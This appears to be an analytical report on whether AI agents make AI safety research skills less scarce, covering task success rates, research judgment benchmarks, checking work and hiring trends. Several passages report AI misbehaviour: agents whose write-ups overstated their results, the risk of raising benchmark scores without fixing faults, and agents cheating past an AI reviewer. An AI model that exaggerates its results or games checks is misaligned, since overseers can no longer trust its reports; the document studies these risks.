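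## Which of these skills are AI agents making less scarce?

Many applicants who fall short of the hiring standard want jobs running experiments, and AI agents have become much better at that work during 2026. Agents could make a skill less scarce by doing so much of the job that employers want fewer people, or by helping people just below the hiring standard meet it. They could also make a skill scarcer if employers need more people to decide what the agents should do and check the results.

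### Running experiments and writing code

The best figures on everyday work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished research tasks staff gave them without human intervention. In October, agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

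AI agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing model-serving code (the software that runs a finished model and returns its answers). Udinmwen (2026) calls the second kind of work "complex inference coding" in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and the mix changed between March and October, which could have had a large effect on the average success rate. Suppose agents always finish 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 26% of the delegated tasks are easy, the average is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and 72% of the tasks are easy, the average rises to 46% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's models did improve over those months, so the change in tasks is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The 25% may also overstate how well agents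 do serving work, because researchers presumably didn't delegate the serving tasks that looked hopeless for agents.

The time an agent saves depends not only on its success rate but also on how long someone takes to check whether it succeeded. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and the person does it from scratch whenever the agent fails. The table shows the average time the person spends per task, including checking.

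| Agent's success rate | Checking takes 30 minutes | Checking takes 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 1.1 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 46% (all two-to-four-hour tasks) | 2.1 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 25% (serving code) | 2.8 hours | 3.8 hours |

An engineer who checks an agent's work quickly saves almost two hours on a monitoring task and about 15 minutes on serving code. One who checks slowly is better off using the agent only for monitoring. Experienced engineers can usually spot a bad solution sooner, which may be why employers told MATS in late 2025 that senior engineers gain more from agents than junior ones.

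For infrastructure engineers, the effect depends on which part of the job they do. Agents can take over much of the monitoring of a long training run, but someone still has to be on call. If ten things go wrong during a run and an agent has a 79% chance of handling each, it has only a 9% chance of handling all ten. Goodfire's changes to SGLang are closer to the serving code that agents usually get wrong. A mistake there could have attached the wrong words to each result without crashing anything. So far, agents have done little to make engineers who can do this work less scarce. That might change soon, since their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

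Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The index gives more weight to tasks that would take people longer, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. In one example of infrastructure work, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer to approve deployment.

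An 11-week outside assessment of Anthropic by a METR team suggests that agents are speeding up progress as well as producing more code. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. METR was measuring how fast the models improved, so we can't infer from even the higher estimates how many engineers Anthropic needs.

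### Problems that come with a score

Agents do best when they can measure their own progress. In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, a study of ten faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude received a model with a fault and a benchmark that measured the fault. It tried a fix, checked the score and used it to choose what to try next. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks.

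Claude found fixes for all ten faults without making the models less capable, and its best methods beat the researchers'. On deception, Claude closed 85% of what Anthropic calls the safety gap, while the researchers closed 20%. An agent that sees its score after every attempt might learn to raise the score without fixing the fault, so Anthropic also tested the best methods on benchmarks it had withheld and in long adversarial conversations. The methods still worked, including on models up to 4.7 times as large.

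Eight hours isn't long for a person to invent a training method and get it working, and a team that had studied deception for months might have done better. But Anthropic also tried giving the agents experienced researchers' ideas as a starting point, and it didn't improve the results, at least on these problems.

This closely resembles the job of an Iterator, the type of researcher employers told MATS in 2024 they needed in the largest numbers. But the agents were given ten faults that someone had already identified, and a way to measure each one. A safety team often starts with a vaguer worry, such as that a model behaves differently when it seems that nobody is checking, and has to work out what to measure.

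In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the more open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Safety researchers study this as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and outperformed human researchers. Here too, they could tell how well an idea had worked by testing the strong model afterwards.

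### Choosing what to work on

AI has done much worse on tests of research judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) showed models pairs of proposals for experimental safety research and asked which one experienced researchers preferred. According to Anthropic, researchers often disagree about such choices, so the benchmark, which has 92 comparisons, focuses on cases where they agree. The best model matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human expert.

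With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, since the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. In November Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) that two scored near 50% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower. A model that guessed would score 45% or less about one time in six, so a score somewhat below half needn't mean that Astra prefers bad research. It's still striking that the newer models did no better, given how much they had improved at programming and mathematics.

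TASTE measures agreement with today's researchers, though, and nobody ran the 92 pairs of projects to see which ones were worth doing. A model that recognised a good idea before most researchers did would score lower. The human figure of 77% has the same limitation, because it measures how often an expert agrees with other experts.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, avoided this problem by giving models a task with a known good answer. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked models to invent a better method of training AI and compared the results with a recent human method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the human method, so they could not succeed by reproducing it. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%. Two newer models had already seen the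 method and did better, but still didn't fully solve the task.

Epoch AI's result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's, since in both cases agents could run experiments and measure the outcome. One difference is that Anthropic's agents had to beat what 28 people could produce in a working day, while Epoch AI's models had to beat a method good enough for researchers to have noticed it, presumably after many other ideas had failed. Agents may be better than most researchers at finding a decent fix quickly but still far from matching the field's best ideas. Epoch AI's result also covers only one method, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 are no longer their makers' best models.

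OpenAI's researchers seem to see the same weakness, at least for now. In interviews for the company's report, they criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". According to The Rundown AI, they credited people with the ideas sampled from GPT-6 Astra's development. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

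Agents could also reduce the need for judgment about which projects to pursue, even if they lack that judgment themselves. A team with two promising projects and time for only one benefits a lot from someone who usually picks the better one. If agents can try both in a week, the team can compare the results instead. This works only when experiments are cheap to run, and the team must still be able to tell a real result from one produced by a broken grader. The ability to choose between small experiments could therefore become less valuable fairly soon, while the ability to scope a month-long run on hundreds of GPUs, or to interpret a strange result, keeps its value.

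### Checking the results

When agents do more research, people have more to check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. OpenAI made further corrections later that month. Mathematics is unusually easy to check because a computer can verify a formal proof. Safety teams have no comparable program for checking whether a model has stopped lying or has learned when to lie.

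The agents' own reports aren't a safe substitute, because the models' write-ups in Epoch AI's training test overstated their results. Finding the exaggeration takes much the same skill as diagnosing a training run whose reward suddenly jumps.

People who do this checking need to know the subject well. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of the answers, for example to check or revise them. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request required more scientific expertise.

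Agents could increase demand for evaluation engineers. An agent needs a benchmark before it can improve a model's score, so as agents do more research, someone has to build more tests. Agents can already help run those tests, but METR found that they could not yet design useful ones. Fixes that raise scores quickly also make benchmarks obsolete sooner, which would add to the work of replacing them.

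There is a similar gap in ordinary work between finishing a task and doing it to an employer's standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how six models did on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. An employer would need someone to bring that work up to standard, and a junior hire who is still learning the standard may not be able to.

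Whether agents make security engineers less scarce depends on how quickly agents improve at attacking systems compared with defending them. None of the tests above involved designing a chip or breaking into one, so they provide little evidence about chip-security engineers.

### What employers predicted

The organisations MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected agents to reduce demand for junior people who run other people's experiments, and they expected more demand for Connectors, who start new research directions. Kidd, of MATS, expects managers to become the most sought-after group.

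The prediction about Connectors follows from arithmetic. Suppose a team of ten spends 60% of its time running experiments and 40% choosing questions and interpreting results. If agents make the experiments five times as fast, each project takes 52% as long as before, and choosing and interpreting take up 77% of that time. The team would then want nearly eight people on that work instead of four. Liao and colleagues argue more generally that speeding up some scientific tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

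The effect of agents on demand for managers is less clear. An organisation with more projects needs more people to coordinate them, but if each researcher works with agents instead of junior colleagues, there are fewer people to manage. A researcher who sets goals for several agents and reviews their work is also doing something like management, so demand for management skills might increase without creating many manager posts.

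Job adverts from 2026 fit the prediction about juniors best. Few of the openings in AIS Hiring Snapshot's June sample were clearly open to beginners, and METR's pay ranges suggest that it may have stopped hiring at the most junior level. But employers already had another reason to avoid juniors, which is that they need supervision. Without a similar count from before agents became useful, we can't tell how much of the scarcity of junior posts is due to agents.

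Job adverts offer much less support for the other two predictions. Anthropic's interpretability team, for example, was hiring engineers and scientists but no managers. Few employers advertised for people to start new research directions, but the lack of adverts proves little because Connectors often start organisations or win grants instead of answering adverts. Demand for people who build things remained strong at Anthropic and METR. The forecasts covered the next two years, so they still have about a year to come true.

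Some employers now ask for skills that would have made little sense a few years ago, such as supervising agents (at UK AISI) or using AI to automate research (at ARC).

Few employers have described how AI agents have changed their interviews. The clearest change is at MATS, which now tests applicants' research judgment. Neel Nanda lets applicants use AI in trial projects, so the results depend partly on how well applicants direct it. METR's puzzle about cheating past an AI reviewer is good practice for catching agents that cheat this way.

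Applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools did about as well on its test as the top scorers. This is puzzling because models do little better than chance on TASTE. Perhaps writing a persuasive assessment of one proposal is easier than choosing between two, or perhaps those applicants had good judgment anyway. Either way, an employer who relies on a written take-home test may select people for judgment they don't have.

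### Could cheaper experiments increase demand for engineers?

A rival view is that agents make engineers more sought after. If each experiment takes less of an engineer's time, experiments that used to take too much time become worth running, and a team may run so many more that it needs extra engineers. The economist William Stanley Jevons made a similar argument in 1865, observing that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption.

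AI safety teams have plenty of experiments waiting to be run. Wen and colleagues write that Anthropic has "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". MATS heard in 2024 that safety teams at frontier companies had long backlogs. These teams could keep more productive engineers busy for a long time.

Whether a team would hire more engineers depends on its budget. Suppose an experiment takes 40 hours of an engineer's time at $200 an hour and $2,000 of computing, so it costs $10,000. With agents, it takes ten hours of the engineer's time, $1,000 of agent use and the same $2,000 of computing, so it costs $5,000. On a fixed budget, the team could run twice as many experiments, but each would take a quarter of the engineering time, so the team would need half as many engineers. It would keep all its engineers only if its budget doubled, and hire more only if its budget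 more than doubled.

The rival view is weaker when experiments are expensive. If the computing for an experiment costs $100,000 instead of $2,000, agents reduce the total cost by less than 5%. The team can then run only about 5% more experiments, and it needs only about a quarter of its engineers. The rival view therefore works better for small studies of finished models than for large training runs, unless the engineers can also make the computing cheaper.

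Agents can also be expensive. OpenAI valued its median researcher's agent use in October at $2,400 a day, based on list prices. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000, more than the highest salary METR offers for evaluation work. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but nonprofits often have to, so agents may relieve shortages at the frontier companies well before they relieve them at small organisations.

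In a survey of 101 people in OpenAI's report, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount in return for three months of access to frontier agents. If six people with agents produce as much as ten without, each person has become about 67% more productive. A company might respond by cutting four jobs, or by hiring more people because each now produces so much, so the survey isn't clear evidence for the forecast of fewer jobs.

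The two views predict different trends in engineers' pay and headcount, so looking at both together would help test them. If agents are replacing engineers, employers that use agents heavily should want fewer engineers for a given budget, and engineers' pay should rise more slowly than pay for managers and research leads. If cheaper experiments are creating work, the number of engineers should grow at least as fast as budgets, and their pay at least as fast as pay for those other roles. Growth in engineering jobs alone wouldn't support the second view, because the whole field is growing. An employer that doubles its budget and employs 50% more engineers has a quarter fewer engineers per dollar.

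OpenAI already includes research experiments among its measures of output. If it also published how many experiments each engineer supports, and how long a typical experiment waits for an engineer and for chips, outsiders could see whether hiring another engineer would get more research done. If most experiments in the queue are waiting for chips, more engineers would mostly make the queue longer.

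Junior hiring could show sooner which view is right. If engineers remain the main limit on research and agents help newcomers do work that used to take years of experience, employers will probably start hiring people they would have rejected in 2025. They might stop requiring a minimum number of years of experience, or have juniors work with agents while a senior engineer reviews the results. If agents are replacing newcomers instead, employers will probably keep advertising for experienced engineers while the few junior posts disappear.
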